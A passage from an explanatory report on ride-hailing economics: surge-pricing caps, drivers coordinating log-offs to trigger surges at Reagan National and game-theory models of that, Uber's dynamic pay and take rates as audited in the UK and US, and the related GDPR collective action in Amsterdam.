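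Uber had been criticised for raising fares during the 2014 Sydney hostage crisis, and it applied that lesson when it suspended surge pricing at JFK during the 2017 taxi strike. But a cheap substitute can weaken strikers' position, though it is unclear whether it did so at JFK. Holding fares down during a rush could even reduce the number of trips Uber completes, because drivers may spend more time travelling to distant passengers. The critics were reacting to the appearance that Uber was undermining the strike, which counts of cars and passengers don't measure.

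### What caps can and can't do

In July 2014, five months before the Sydney siege, Uber agreed with New York's attorney general to limit its prices in emergencies ("abnormal disruptions of the market"). Fares had to stay within the range of the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest prices, according to Associated Press' *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber* (2014). Excluding those prices prevents one exceptional night from raising the cap.

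Uber used the cap during winter storm Juno in January 2015, limiting fares to 2.8 times the base level, according to Mediaite's *NYC Brokers Deal with Uber to Cap Surge Pricing, Warns Other Companies*. That was far below the ninefold fares that Mediaite said were possible on some nights, but slightly above the 2.7 multiplier that applied just before the New Year outage, so the cap blocked extreme prices but still allowed a large surge. Uber could announce the limit beforehand because storms can be forecast, but it can't do so for an attack.

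The agreement lasted three years, according to Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*, so its formula no longer binds Uber. The price-gouging law behind it, which New York passed in the late 1970s after heating oil prices rose, is still in force.

India caps fares at all times. Its 2025 national guidelines let platforms charge up to twice the base fare at peak hours, up from 1.5 times, and require them to charge at least half the base fare at other times, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Allows Cab Aggregators to Charge Up to 2-Times of Base Fare*. The central government advised states to adopt the rules within three months and let them add their own, according to Deccan Chronicle's *New Cab Aggregator Rules Allow Fares Up to 2x During Peak Hours*. Outlook Business' *Maharashtra Govt Issues Draft Rules to Regulate Ride-Hailing Platforms* describes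 draft rules in Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai, that would set a stricter limit of 1.5 times the base fare.

Judging by the American data, a cap of 2 would have changed nothing after the concert in New York, where the multiplier peaked at 1.8, and would have affected few trips in Houston. On New Year's Eve it would have kept the multiplier well below Uber's 2.7. A cap like this therefore matters most during the worst shortages, when wild goose chases are also most likely. Castillo's estimates don't measure its effect, because they assume Uber could respond to losing surge pricing by raising its fares at all other times.

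In India, where the evidence comes mostly from complaints, passengers have been paying extra outside the regulated fare. The Pioneer's *Govt orders Ola, Uber, Rapido, InDrive to remove advance tipping features* (2026) reported that apps suggested "advance tips" of 10 to 100 rupees during peak hours or bad weather to get a driver to accept a ride. IANS's *Maha govt orders action against app-based taxi firms* (2026) reported in June that drivers in Maharashtra accepted rides, demanded more money and cancelled if the passenger refused.

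Economists would expect this if the legal fare were too low to attract enough drivers. That doesn't prove the cap caused the payments, since drivers can demand extra whenever cars are scarce, and the complaints don't show how often fares had reached the limit. An advance tip works much like a surge price, except that passengers have to guess how much is enough.

In August 2026, the transport ministry ordered the platforms to remove advance tipping and allow tips only after a ride. In September, the consumer affairs secretary, Nidhi Khare, called advance tipping misleading and an unfair trade practice, according to IANS's *Cab aggregators ordered to discontinue advance tipping option before ride booking* (2026). The order protects passengers from pressure to pay more, but it doesn't increase the number of cars available when it rains.

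## How do drivers create shortages to raise prices?

Because surge pricing responds to the number of available drivers, a group of drivers can raise the fare by logging off together. They can then log back on and take trips at the higher fare.

### The parking lot at Reagan National

In May 2019, the local television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers were creating shortages every night at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, DC. According to its report, *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, the airport's lot for Uber and Lyft filled with 120 to 150 drivers, who sometimes waited for hours. Several times a night, they all switched off their apps for a minute or two, waited for the fare to rise, and switched the apps back on.

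*Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) quotes a driver who said that the drivers knew when planes would land and logged off about five minutes before. The surge then added $10 or $12 to the fare, and sometimes $19.

The drivers said they created shortages because Uber kept 35 to 40% of the fare and they couldn't cover their expenses. Lyft answered that most drivers earned an average of $20 an hour, and warned that anyone who manipulated fares could lose their account. Uber said the behaviour was neither widespread nor allowed, and that it had technical safeguards against it. Drive United, an informal drivers' union, didn't deny the practice and said nobody should be surprised by it while drivers' demands for a living wage went unanswered.

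Uber's statement that the practice wasn't widespread is hard to reconcile with what drivers had been saying for years. In 2017 the researchers Mareike Möhlmann, Lior Zalmanson and Ola Henfridsson interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts from the forum UberPeople. The University of Warwick published an exchange from the forum in which one driver told colleagues to stay logged off until the surge. Another warned that Uber would find out, and the first replied that Uber already knew, because it happened every week. After the airport story, drivers elsewhere in the United States said they did the same, according to Digital Trends' *Uber drivers reportedly triggering higher fares through Surge Club*. Tripathy's 2021 dissertation, *Optimal Strategies in Platform Economies*, reports that researchers at Didi had seen it too.

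These accounts show that drivers in many places had worked out how surge pricing responds to a shortage. They are weaker evidence of how often this worked, since a forum post can call for a log-off that never happens. Pay may not have been the only motive. In Solman (2017), *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing*, the three researchers describe drivers trying to regain some control over their work from software that tracked and ranked them.

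### A game for two drivers

Logging off is risky for a driver who can't rely on the others to do the same. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020) modelled this risk as a game between two drivers in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*. Each driver can take one passenger, and on average between one and two passengers want a ride. When passengers outnumber online drivers, the fare is:

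fare = base fare + maximum surge × (passengers − online drivers) / passengers

Suppose there are two drivers and an average of 1.5 passengers, the base fare is $10 and the maximum surge is $10. If both drivers stay online, each has a 75% chance of a $10 trip, so each can expect to earn $7.50. If one logs off, the fare rises to $13.33 and the driver who stayed online is certain to get a passenger. The other logs back on before the fare drops but has only a 50% chance of a passenger, so can expect to earn $6.67. If both log off, the fare rises to $20, and each has a 75% chance of a trip after logging back on, so each can expect to earn $15.

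The same formula gives very different games when demand or the maximum surge changes:

| Passengers and maximum surge | Both stay online | Only one logs off | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 passengers, $10 | $7.50 each | $6.67 for that driver, $13.33 for the other | $15 each |
| 1.8 passengers, $10 | $9 each | $11.56 for that driver, $14.44 for the other | $18 each |
| 1.1 passengers, $5 | $5.50 each | $1.05 for that driver, $10.45 for the other | $8.25 each |

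With 1.5 passengers, each driver does best by copying the other, so both staying online and both logging off are Nash equilibria, outcomes where neither driver can gain by changing only their own choice. The drivers earn twice as much if both log off, but each has to trust the other to do it. With 1.8 passengers, there is nearly enough work for both, so each driver earns more by logging off, whatever the other does. With 1.1 passengers and a maximum surge of $5, the drivers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would earn more if both logged off, but each earns more by staying online, whatever the other does.

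These payoffs assume that passengers will pay any fare. If every extra dollar drove away 3% of them, the game with 1.5 passengers would also become a prisoner's dilemma. Two drivers who logged off together would earn $10.50 each, but either could earn $13.33 by staying online instead.

In a larger group, one driver has almost no effect on the fare. If 100 drivers face 100 passengers and the maximum surge is $10, a single driver who logs off raises the fare by 10 cents. The drivers have to act together, which is much easier in an airport lot where they can talk to each other than on city streets.

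Schröder and colleagues also simulated an airport with 160 drivers. When everyone stayed online, drivers earned an average of $12.07 an hour. When they cooperated by logging off for up to 20 minutes at a time, fares spiked repeatedly for short periods and average earnings rose 13%, to $13.64 an hour.

### Looking for the same spikes elsewhere

To test whether real fares behaved like this, Schröder and colleagues collected about 28 million Uber price estimates between 31 May and 25 June 2019. The estimates covered 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents and were taken every 2 to 30 seconds.

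Fares also change without manipulation, because slow traffic makes trips longer and more expensive. The researchers subtracted the base cost (time, distance and fixed fees) from each fare. They measured how much the remainder changed each minute, as a share of the base cost, and fitted two bell curves to the changes. The narrow curve covered rounding errors and the slow effects of traffic, with typical changes of about 0.3% a minute, and the wide curve covered surges, with typical changes of about 5%.

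A route resembled the one from Reagan National if its surges were both strong and frequent. Six routes had this pattern: one each in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and Chennai, and two in New York. Brussels and Johannesburg had no significant surges, while San Francisco had strong but infrequent ones. The method also wrongly picked out Los Angeles and Lisbon, where a closer look at the fares didn't show the same pattern.

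At Reagan National, the researchers compared surges with a rough measure of demand, the number of seats on arriving planes. On the evening of 4 June, surges of about $10 recurred from 7 p.m. until 3 a.m., each lasting around 20 minutes. Their correlation with arriving seats was at most 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. Fares for Uber Black, the company's premium service, hardly surged that day, which also suggests that a rush of passengers wasn't the cause.

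The comparison with planes is less informative than it seems. The drivers said they timed their log-offs by landings, so deliberate surges should also follow landings. Planes were landing about every two minutes, so almost any surge would have come shortly before or after a landing.

For the other cities, the only evidence is a similar price pattern. Schröder and colleagues think deliberate shortages are the likely explanation, but acknowledge that the pattern doesn't directly imply them. They couldn't see how many drivers were online. All 12 of their routes from railway stations had fairly strong surges, which a trainload of people ordering cars at once could easily cause. The simulation doesn't settle the question either, because the researchers chose the 20-minute limit that determines how long its surges last, whereas the drivers at Reagan National reportedly logged off for only a minute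 or two.

Uber could investigate this much more directly because it knows when each driver logs off. Zalmanson told Youn that only the company could identify these patterns with near certainty.

### When the trick costs drivers money

Drivers can also lose by creating shortages. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) models a city district where drivers log off when the fare falls below one agreed level and return when it rises above another. While they are offline, the platform gradually raises the fare. When they return, it has too many idle cars and lowers the fare to attract passengers, until the drivers log off again. No driver wants to return early, because a driver who is online alone will probably have to drive far to each pickup.

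This cycle can continue even though it leaves drivers worse off. In one example, the best steady fare is $8, while the fare in the cycle swings between $3 and $9 (with the model's units scaled to dollars and the cost of the trip itself left out). Drivers' total earnings, minus the cost of their waiting time, fall by 78%, because they wait longer and many take trips for far less than $8. Yu and colleagues prove that drivers as a group lose from any stable cycle if the market is dense enough for pickups to be short. Passengers gain in the example because their average fare is lower, but the model assumes that people who find no car give up immediately instead of waiting.

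The two models reach different conclusions about whether drivers benefit, mainly because they describe different markets. In the airport simulation, about 100 drivers are idle on average, and they can earn more as a group by serving fewer passengers at a higher fare, as a cartel would. In Yu and colleagues' model, every driver who arrives eventually takes a trip, so drivers can't serve fewer passengers. A parking lot where drivers sometimes wait for hours looks more like the airport simulation, so the drivers there were probably right to think that surges helped them.

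### Floors, bonuses and freeze periods

Yu and colleagues propose a price floor to stop the cycles. If fares rise and fall at the same speed, drivers spend half of each cycle offline. The platform then has to find trips for a whole cycle's worth of drivers in the other half, which requires a fare low enough to double the usual demand ($6 in their example). With a floor between $6 and $8, the platform can't lower the fare enough to clear the backlog of drivers, so the cycle can't repeat. The proof covers only drivers who log off and on at agreed fares, and a group might find a more complicated scheme that still works.

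Slower price changes would also weaken the incentive to wait offline, but they would have to be very slow. For a driver whose time is worth $20 an hour, waiting can pay whenever the fare rises by more than 33 cents a minute. A platform that kept fare increases below that rate could hardly respond to a sudden rush.

Tripathy considers two ways to discourage drivers from logging off to raise fares. One is a bonus for drivers who stay online after a trip, just large enough to match what they could earn by colluding. The other is a freeze period, which keeps drivers who log off from returning in time to get the high fare. In this model, a long enough freeze period always ends collusion and costs the platform nothing. The bonus is worth paying only if collusion doesn't increase the platform's total fares.

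The bonus leaves drivers earning as much as they did by colluding, whereas the freeze period returns them to the pay they were complaining about. The freeze could also penalise drivers who log off for ordinary reasons, such as eating or taking a trip on another app. Most of the drivers in the 2017 study used more than one platform.

A platform may not want to end collusion, since it keeps a share of the higher fares. Tripathy finds that collusion sometimes raises the platform's profit and suggests that this may explain why companies have done so little about it. That result depends on a fixed pricing rule. In *Hiding in plain sight*, Bai, Heese and Tripathy (2023) let the platform choose its prices with collusion in mind, and find that collusion can substantially harm both the platform and its customers. The harm is greatest when many people may want a ride and few other drivers are nearby.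 A bonus often works nearly as well as the best possible pricing policy. They advise platforms to plan as though every driver might collude, because this costs little if the drivers are honest.

These results all come from models. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) points out that such models assume drivers know the pricing rule and respond with perfect rationality. Drivers who feel cheated might keep logging off even when it no longer raises their earnings, and drivers who distrust each other might never start.

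### Why a cap may not help

Schröder and colleagues mention that a cap on the surge followed the first reports from Reagan National. They doubt that caps work, because drivers can make up for a lower maximum by logging off in greater numbers.

Suppose 100 drivers face 100 possible passengers, the base fare is $10 and each extra dollar deters five passengers. The drivers' total income is highest at a fare of $15, when 75 passengers pay a total of $1,125, compared with $1,000 at the base fare. If the maximum surge is $20, 25 drivers have to log off to raise the fare by $5. If the maximum is $10, 50 have to log off. In both cases, 75 passengers pay $15 each and the other 25 go without a ride.

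A lower maximum surge can even encourage drivers to log off when a high fare would drive too many passengers away. This happens in the two-driver game if there are two passengers on average and each extra dollar reduces demand by 3%. With a maximum surge of $20, each driver earns more by staying online, whatever the other does. With a maximum of $5, each earns more by logging off, because the surge is small enough that most passengers will still be there when the driver returns.

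This argument partly depends on how the cap works. In the model, lowering the maximum also makes the fare rise more slowly as drivers log off, so more of them have to take part. A platform could instead keep its formula and refuse to charge above a certain limit. Once the fare reached that limit, extra log-offs would not raise it further. If the limit were low, drivers would have little to gain, but the limit would also apply during real shortages.

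### Learning the rule from inside

The drivers at Reagan National were unavailable while they were logged off, so the data they gave Uber was true. That makes a log-off harder to police than a fake accident report on Waze, which data from other users' phones can disprove. Uber's count of available drivers was accurate, but Uber could no longer tell from it whether there was a shortage, as Goodhart's law would predict.

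The drivers didn't need Uber's secret formula either. They could see the fare on their phones, so each time they logged off they learned what to expect the next time. People who work inside an automated system can learn how it responds to them and adjust their behaviour to get the response they want. One driver in the 2017 study wanted to avoid UberPool, the shared-ride service, and ignored its requests. After two or three days Uber stopped sending them, possibly as a punishment.

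Yu and colleagues describe a similar case at the delivery company DoorDash, which raised the pay for a job each time a driver declined it. Many drivers responded by refusing every delivery that paid less than $7. Raising pay after a refusal is a sensible way to price an unpleasant job, since drivers know more about the job than the company does. But the more closely a system responds to a few people's choices, the more easily they can control the result.

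## How do platforms steer drivers, and what happened to pay?

The drivers at Reagan National had found a way to change Uber's prices, but Uber has many more ways to influence its drivers. Because most drivers choose their own hours and can refuse a trip, Uber steers them by changing what they see on their phones and what each trip pays.

### Reasons to keep driving

Noam Scheiber described several of these methods in his April 2017 New York Times article *How Uber Uses Psychological Tricks to Push Its Drivers' Buttons*. One was the earnings target. A driver who tried to log off might see a message that he was $10 short of $330 and be asked whether he was sure he wanted to stop. The $330 figure was arbitrary. A driver is always a few dollars short of some figure, so a platform can show a message like this whenever it wants more cars on the road.

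Another was the next-trip offer, which reaches a driver before the current passenger has got out. Scheiber compared it to Netflix starting the next episode automatically. Some drivers found it hard to stop even for a toilet break, and Uber added a button for pausing requests. The comparison is a little unfair, because back-to-back trips cut drivers' unpaid waiting time and may well raise their hourly earnings. An earnings target has no such benefit. If it keeps a driver working into a quiet part of the evening, their hourly pay falls and the other drivers face more competition.

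Uber replied, correctly, that any driver could stop at the tap of a button, but with some of the tools, stopping costs drivers money. Suppose a platform promises $12 extra for completing three trips in a row without refusing one. A driver who has finished two then gets an offer of $5 for a long drive to the suburbs. The trip isn't worth taking for $5, but it pays $17 with the bonus, so she accepts. If she refused, she would lose a bonus she had mostly earned.

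Heat maps, which colour the busy districts, put less pressure on drivers because the platform promises nothing to those who follow them. They are also cheaper for the platform, since a driver who crosses town to reach a busy district pays for the fuel, even if surge pricing has ended by the time they arrive.

Platforms still use methods like these. Uber's UK podcast for drivers has episodes on Uber Pro, a rewards scheme with status levels, and Trip Radar, which shows nearby trips that several drivers can request. Gridwise, a company that collects data on gig work, reports in *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* (2026) that bonus and incentive pay rose in the United States in the second quarter of 2026. But the biggest change since Scheiber's investigation is in the pay for the trip itself.

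### A new price for every trip

When Uber launched in the UK, a fare depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed 20% of it, later 25%. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gave Uber and its drivers a shared interest. If Uber raised a fare by £4 under a 25% commission, the driver got £3 of it.

Dynamic pay, which is set trip by trip, removed that link. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay can now change separately, so Uber's take rate, the share of the fare that it keeps, varies too. Uber introduced the system in London in February 2023 as "dynamic pricing" and extended it to the rest of the UK by that summer. The price depends on the pickup and drop-off points, the time, the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors that Uber hasn't disclosed.

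American drivers had encountered a similar system earlier. In The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), an Uber spokesman listed base fares, the trip's expected length and duration, demand at the destination and surge pricing among the factors that determined pay. He didn't answer when asked whether the list was complete. He said Uber had seen no effect on earnings in cities that had used the system for more than six months.

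Drivers benefit from seeing what a trip pays before they accept it. Under the old system, they knew the formula for their pay but often not the destination. They no longer know the formula, and although they can reject a bad offer, they can't tell whether a better one is likely in five minutes. UK drivers also can't see the passenger's fare in the app, and Uber forbids them to ask.

In February 2024 Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that the company's focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Binns and colleagues quote him as saying that this would draw on drivers' preferences and patterns of behaviour. He may have meant choosing which driver sees a trip, which could spare drivers offers they would never accept. He may also have meant paying two drivers differently for the same trip. A driver who sees only their own offer can't tell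 the difference.

### Why waiting drivers are cheap

In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that Uber drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available to accept a trip. Uber changed some of its practices after the ruling but still pays only for the time between accepting a trip and dropping the passenger off.

Suppose a district produces 20 trips an hour, each of which takes 20 minutes, including the drive to the pickup, and pays the driver £10. The platform pays out £200 an hour, however many drivers share it:

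| Drivers logged in | Platform's payout per hour | Average pay per driver per hour | Share of time with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £200 | £20.00 | 67% |
| 16 | £200 | £12.50 | 42% |

The six extra drivers cost the platform almost nothing, but each of the original ten loses £7.50 an hour. One driver told Binns and colleagues, "They have no cost, but we have cost". With more drivers, passengers get a car sooner, which may bring the platform more business.

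Drivers also become less selective when many of them are waiting. A driver who has waited half an hour, and knows that somebody else will take a poor trip, will probably accept it, while one who expects another offer within two minutes can turn it down.

There are limits to how far a platform can take this. Drivers will leave if their hourly pay falls far enough, though they may leave slowly if they have already paid for a car and a licence. Platforms also need some idle drivers to avoid wild goose chases. The extra cars add to traffic and pollution, and the platform's payout doesn't reflect those costs. New York City has tried to make platforms bear some of these costs by tying the pay rate to idle time.

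### An audit of 258 drivers

Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, studied how dynamic pay had affected drivers in the UK. They used an algorithm audit, which tests an automated system's behaviour from its outputs or records. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, and 258 drivers who used their legal right to a copy of their data. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

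The researchers calculated hourly pay in two ways. One counts all the time a driver was logged in and available, as the tribunal did, and the other leaves out waiting time, as Uber does. The figures below, adjusted for inflation, compare the year before dynamic pay with the year after. The last row is derived from the other two, which divide the same pay by different numbers of hours.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
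|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Approximate share of time with a job | 60% | 53% | −7 points |

Most of the fall therefore came from longer waits. If drivers had still spent 60% of their time with a job, their pay would have dropped by only about 66p an hour, to £21.54. The other £2.48 came from waiting about half an hour more in an eight-hour shift. In most months since 2023, the drivers in the audit spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

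None of these sums deducts fuel, insurance or repairs. Binns and colleagues adjusted for inflation with the Retail Prices Index, which usually rises faster than the UK's main measure. Using the main measure would make the fall in pay somewhat smaller but wouldn't remove it, and would make almost no difference to the estimate of waiting time.

The average also mixes drivers who stayed with others who joined or left. Drivers who joined later had higher pay, which raised the average for the whole group. The researchers had monthly data for 114 drivers in both years. These drivers' average hourly pay, including waiting time, fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 earning less per hour after the change and 21 earning more. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, which can be true only if £18.52 and £17.07 are not adjusted for inflation.

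The drivers who did better and worse under dynamic pay had earned similar amounts before it, and the researchers found no clear difference in their hours or experience. Those whose pay held up tended to accept more of the trips they were offered. Drivers had told the researchers they suspected Uber of sending fewer offers to people who refused trips. The pattern fits that suspicion, but a driver who accepts more trips also spends less time waiting, whether or not Uber penalises refusals. The pattern fits less well with another common fear, that the algorithm learns who will work for little and pays them less, because the most willing drivers would then have done worst.

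### How a steady average can hide a bigger cut

Before the audit, Uber had said that its take rate had been stable for many years. Binns and colleagues found that the mean take rate did stay at 25%, the same as the old commission, after dynamic pay was introduced. But the median rose from 25% to 29%, and Uber sometimes kept more than half of a fare. On other trips it lost money because it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

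An invented set of five trips shows how all of this can be true together:

| Passenger's fare | Uber's take rate | Uber keeps | Driver gets | Driver's pay at a fixed 25% take rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | −10% | −£1.00 | £11.00 | £7.50 |
| £12 | 25% | £3.00 | £9.00 | £9.00 |
| £20 | 29% | £5.80 | £14.20 | £15.00 |
| £25 | 36% | £9.00 | £16.00 | £18.75 |
| £40 | 45% | £18.00 | £22.00 | £30.00 |

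The mean of the five take rates is exactly 25%, and the median is 29%, but Uber keeps £34.80 of the £107 passengers paid, or about 33%. Drivers get £72.20, compared with £80.25 under the old commission. The mean is lower than Uber's overall share because it weights the £10 trip and the £40 trip equally, so a loss on one cheap trip offsets a large cut of an expensive one.

The real trips had a similar pattern. Where Uber's take rate was higher, passengers paid more per minute and drivers earned less per minute. Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept for each hour of a driver's trip time rose by 38%, from £8.47 in the period before February 2022 to £11.70 after dynamic pay began. These figures are before Uber's other costs, and dynamic pay doesn't explain all of the increase. The earlier period includes 2020, when the commission in these records was still 20%, and rising prices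 also account for part of the increase if the figures aren't adjusted for inflation. The researchers couldn't calculate take rates for the year immediately before dynamic pay, because Uber's records no longer included passengers' fares.

Uber calculates the rate differently. The weekly statements it now gives UK drivers separate out passengers' discounts and third-party charges such as airport fees. Suppose the full fare is £20, the driver gets £14 and Uber gives the passenger £2 off. Uber's share would be £6, or 30%, by the audit's method, and about £4 by Uber's. Uber's method is better for measuring what the company earns, and the audit's for measuring how much of a trip's listed price reaches the driver, who had no say in the discount.

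### Did dynamic pay cause the fall?

The 258 drivers were volunteers from among about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. Drivers with complaints about their pay have more reason to give their records to a workers' organisation, so the group may include too many who had done badly. Its mix of men and women was similar to official figures for the trade, but its drivers were somewhat younger. Selection is a weaker explanation for the change in pay over time, since a driver whose pay was always low would lower the average in both years.

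A bigger difficulty is that dynamic pay wasn't the only thing that changed. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate its effect on pay and waiting from the effects of passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers. Drivers at their workshop complained about a recent influx of new drivers, which one put at 10,000. Longer waits account for most of the lost pay, so an influx could have caused much of the fall even under the old rates. The changes in take rates are easier to attribute to dynamic pay, because a fixed commission can't produce a different split on every trip.

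Even if recruitment was the cause, Uber may still have had a part in it. A platform that pays drivers for waiting has a reason to stop adding them when there isn't enough work, and Uber had much less reason to do so.

The audit's least convincing result is that pay became less predictable. The researchers trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 details, such as distance and time of day. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 data scored −54 for 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers could no longer rely on what they had learned about pay.

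However, a model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 for 2023 and 0.83 for 2024. If the switch to dynamic pay had made the previous year's patterns useless, patterns from six years earlier probably wouldn't have survived it. The score of −54 looks more like a fault in the model or the data, and Uber changed what its fare records contained in February 2022. Models trained on data from after the switch also predicted well, and the one trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024. Drivers may have had to relearn what to expect, but dynamic pay doesn't seem to have made their pay random.

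### How much does Uber keep in the United States?

The highest published estimates come from Len Sherman of Columbia Business School. He examined nine years of records from three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, who had completed about 50,000 trips between them, according to Business Insider's *Uber’s Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026). Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026) reports that each had driven in the same city for at least five years, mostly on standard services.

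Around ten years ago, Uber kept no more than 20% of these drivers' fares, and their pay rose and fell with fares. Pay began to lag behind fares in 2019, when Uber cut drivers' rates. The gap widened sharply in 2022, after Uber started setting the fare and the driver's pay individually for each trip. In 2026, Uber's share of fares passed 50% in some of the cities.

Sherman's figures cover enough trips to be precise for those three drivers, but not for anyone else. A driver's trips all share that driver's city, working hours and habits, and all three drivers found Sherman through an app for analysing earnings. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, cites the study as evidence that Uber's average take rate has passed 50% in "many US cities", but three drivers are too few to support that claim. Sherman's stronger evidence is the timing, because the same pattern appears in three cities and the largest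 change came with the new pay system.

A larger American study found that Uber kept a smaller share of fares. *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), a drivers' union report, used tax data covering more than 1.4 million trips. Uber's average take rose from $4.69 a trip in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024, when it kept 35% of the fare. During surges it sometimes kept over half. The union has an obvious interest in reporting a high figure, and Seattle's rules on minimum driver pay make the city an unusual market.

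The estimates are difficult to compare because they cover different places and treat costs differently:

| Estimate | Coverage | Uber's share |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Average fare, third quarter of 2025 | 21% |
| Binns and colleagues | 258 UK drivers, after dynamic pay | Mean 25%, median 29% |
| *Taking Seattle for a Ride* | Seattle, latest average in data to 2024 | 35% |
| Consumer Reports | Six test trips with one driver in Portland, Oregon | 46% |
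| Sherman | Three drivers in Texas and Florida, 2026 | Above 50% in some cities |

Uber disputes the high figures and gives its own average of 21%. It also called "false" the claim that it became profitable by raising prices and keeping a growing share. In its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026), Uber rejected the magazine's finding that fares for the same journey could differ widely, saying that prices had changed with market conditions and not with the customer.

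Insurance probably explains much of the gap. Uber's page about weekly earnings lists commercial car insurance separately from its service fee and says US states require Uber to carry it. Gridwise's *The 2026 Insurance Fees Report* (2026) puts insurance fees at 21% of what American passengers pay. If a passenger pays $20 and the driver gets $10, Uber appears to keep half. Subtracting $4.20 for insurance leaves $5.80, or 29%, which is still above Uber's average but no longer more than double it.

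Uber attributes the growth of the insurance charge to rising insurance costs, but Jalopnik reports that the line on drivers' receipts also includes "operational expenses", that it varies between nearly identical trips, and that the money goes to an insurance company Uber set up. Uber says the amount depends on things like distance and time of day and isn't tied to the insurance cost of a particular trip. Insurance is a real cost, but outsiders can't tell how much of the charge pays for it. Rising insurance costs also explain the recent trend less well. Gridwise found that insurance costs per trip fell by more than 5% in the year to early 2026, while Uber's average platform fee rose by 14%, to $5.30, in the year to the second quarter. An increase in premium rides probably contributed to the rise in the fee.

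Drivers can receive more money per trip even when their share of the fare shrinks, provided fares rise enough. Average gross pay per trip in the United States was $15.78 in the second quarter of 2026, above the previous peak in 2021, according to the same Gridwise report. Uber's median fare had risen by 10.3% in a year. But gross pay is measured before drivers' expenses, and pay per trip doesn't account for waiting time, which was where the British drivers lost most.

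### The case in Amsterdam

In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International, a foundation linked to the organisation that helped with the Oxford audit, filed a collective action against Uber over dynamic pay at the Amsterdam District Court. The action covers drivers in the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania (TaxiPoint, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). Booth (2026), in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, put the number of drivers at about 241,000. The foundation sued in the Netherlands because the Uber company that it holds jointly responsible for European drivers' data is based there.

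The case relies on data protection law, not employment law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. The foundation, Worker Info Exchange International, argues that Uber sets pay and allocates work through such decisions. It also alleges that Uber unlawfully used drivers' past data to train its algorithms, explained too little about how they work, and sent personal data outside the EU without the required safeguards. On its page for drivers, *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, the foundation asks for compensation, fair pay and an explanation of how Uber calculates pay.

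Much may depend on whether the "decision" is each offer or all of them together. A single offer that is £1 too low has little effect on a driver, who can refuse it, but thousands of such offers determine the driver's annual earnings. Uber could also try to rely on Article 22's exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, though the old fixed rates suggest that it can run a taxi service without setting pay this way.

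The foundation commissioned the consultancy Oxera to estimate the financial damage. Using driver data, Oxera found that affected UK drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, and that their real hourly pay had fallen by £3.44. Dutch drivers had lost €7,500 a year since 2022, and their hourly pay had fallen by €7.15. The two UK figures are consistent for a driver who works about 30 hours a week. The UK hourly loss is close to the £3.14 in the Oxford audit, but this is limited confirmation if both studies used data from the same organisation's members.

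To win damages for a fall in pay, the foundation has to show what drivers would have earned without dynamic pay. That means estimating how many drivers would have joined and how many passengers would have ordered cars at the old prices, which Binns and colleagues couldn't do. Both sides have money at stake in the estimate. Innsworth Capital is funding the case and can receive up to 25% of drivers' compensation if they win. Uber would face a claim of £241 million if each of the 241,000 drivers had lost even £1,000 in total.

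Uber has "categorically rejected" the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026). The case is at an early stage. Under Dutch rules for collective actions, the court must decide whether the foundation can represent the drivers before it considers whether Uber broke the law.

The Dutch data protection authority, working with its French counterpart, CNIL, has already fined Uber almost €825 million over other automated decisions, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) announced on 24 August 2026. The investigation began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, well before dynamic pay reached London. The fine may make it harder for Uber to argue that Article 22 doesn't apply to its drivers at all, but it doesn't settle whether pricing a trip is a decision that the article restricts.

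## What happened when New York tied driver pay to idle time?

A platform that doesn't pay drivers for waiting has little reason to stop adding more of them, which hurts the drivers and everyone who shares the streets with their empty cars. In February 2019, New York City began shifting part of the cost of waiting to the platforms through a minimum pay formula that took drivers' idle time into account.

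Vice's *The Lockout* reports that New York had more than 120,000 for-hire vehicles in 2019, up from fewer than 40,000 before Uber arrived. *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* (Koustas, Parrott and Reich, 2020) found that their drivers spent about 40% of their working time between rides.

### Do ride-hailing cars slow traffic?

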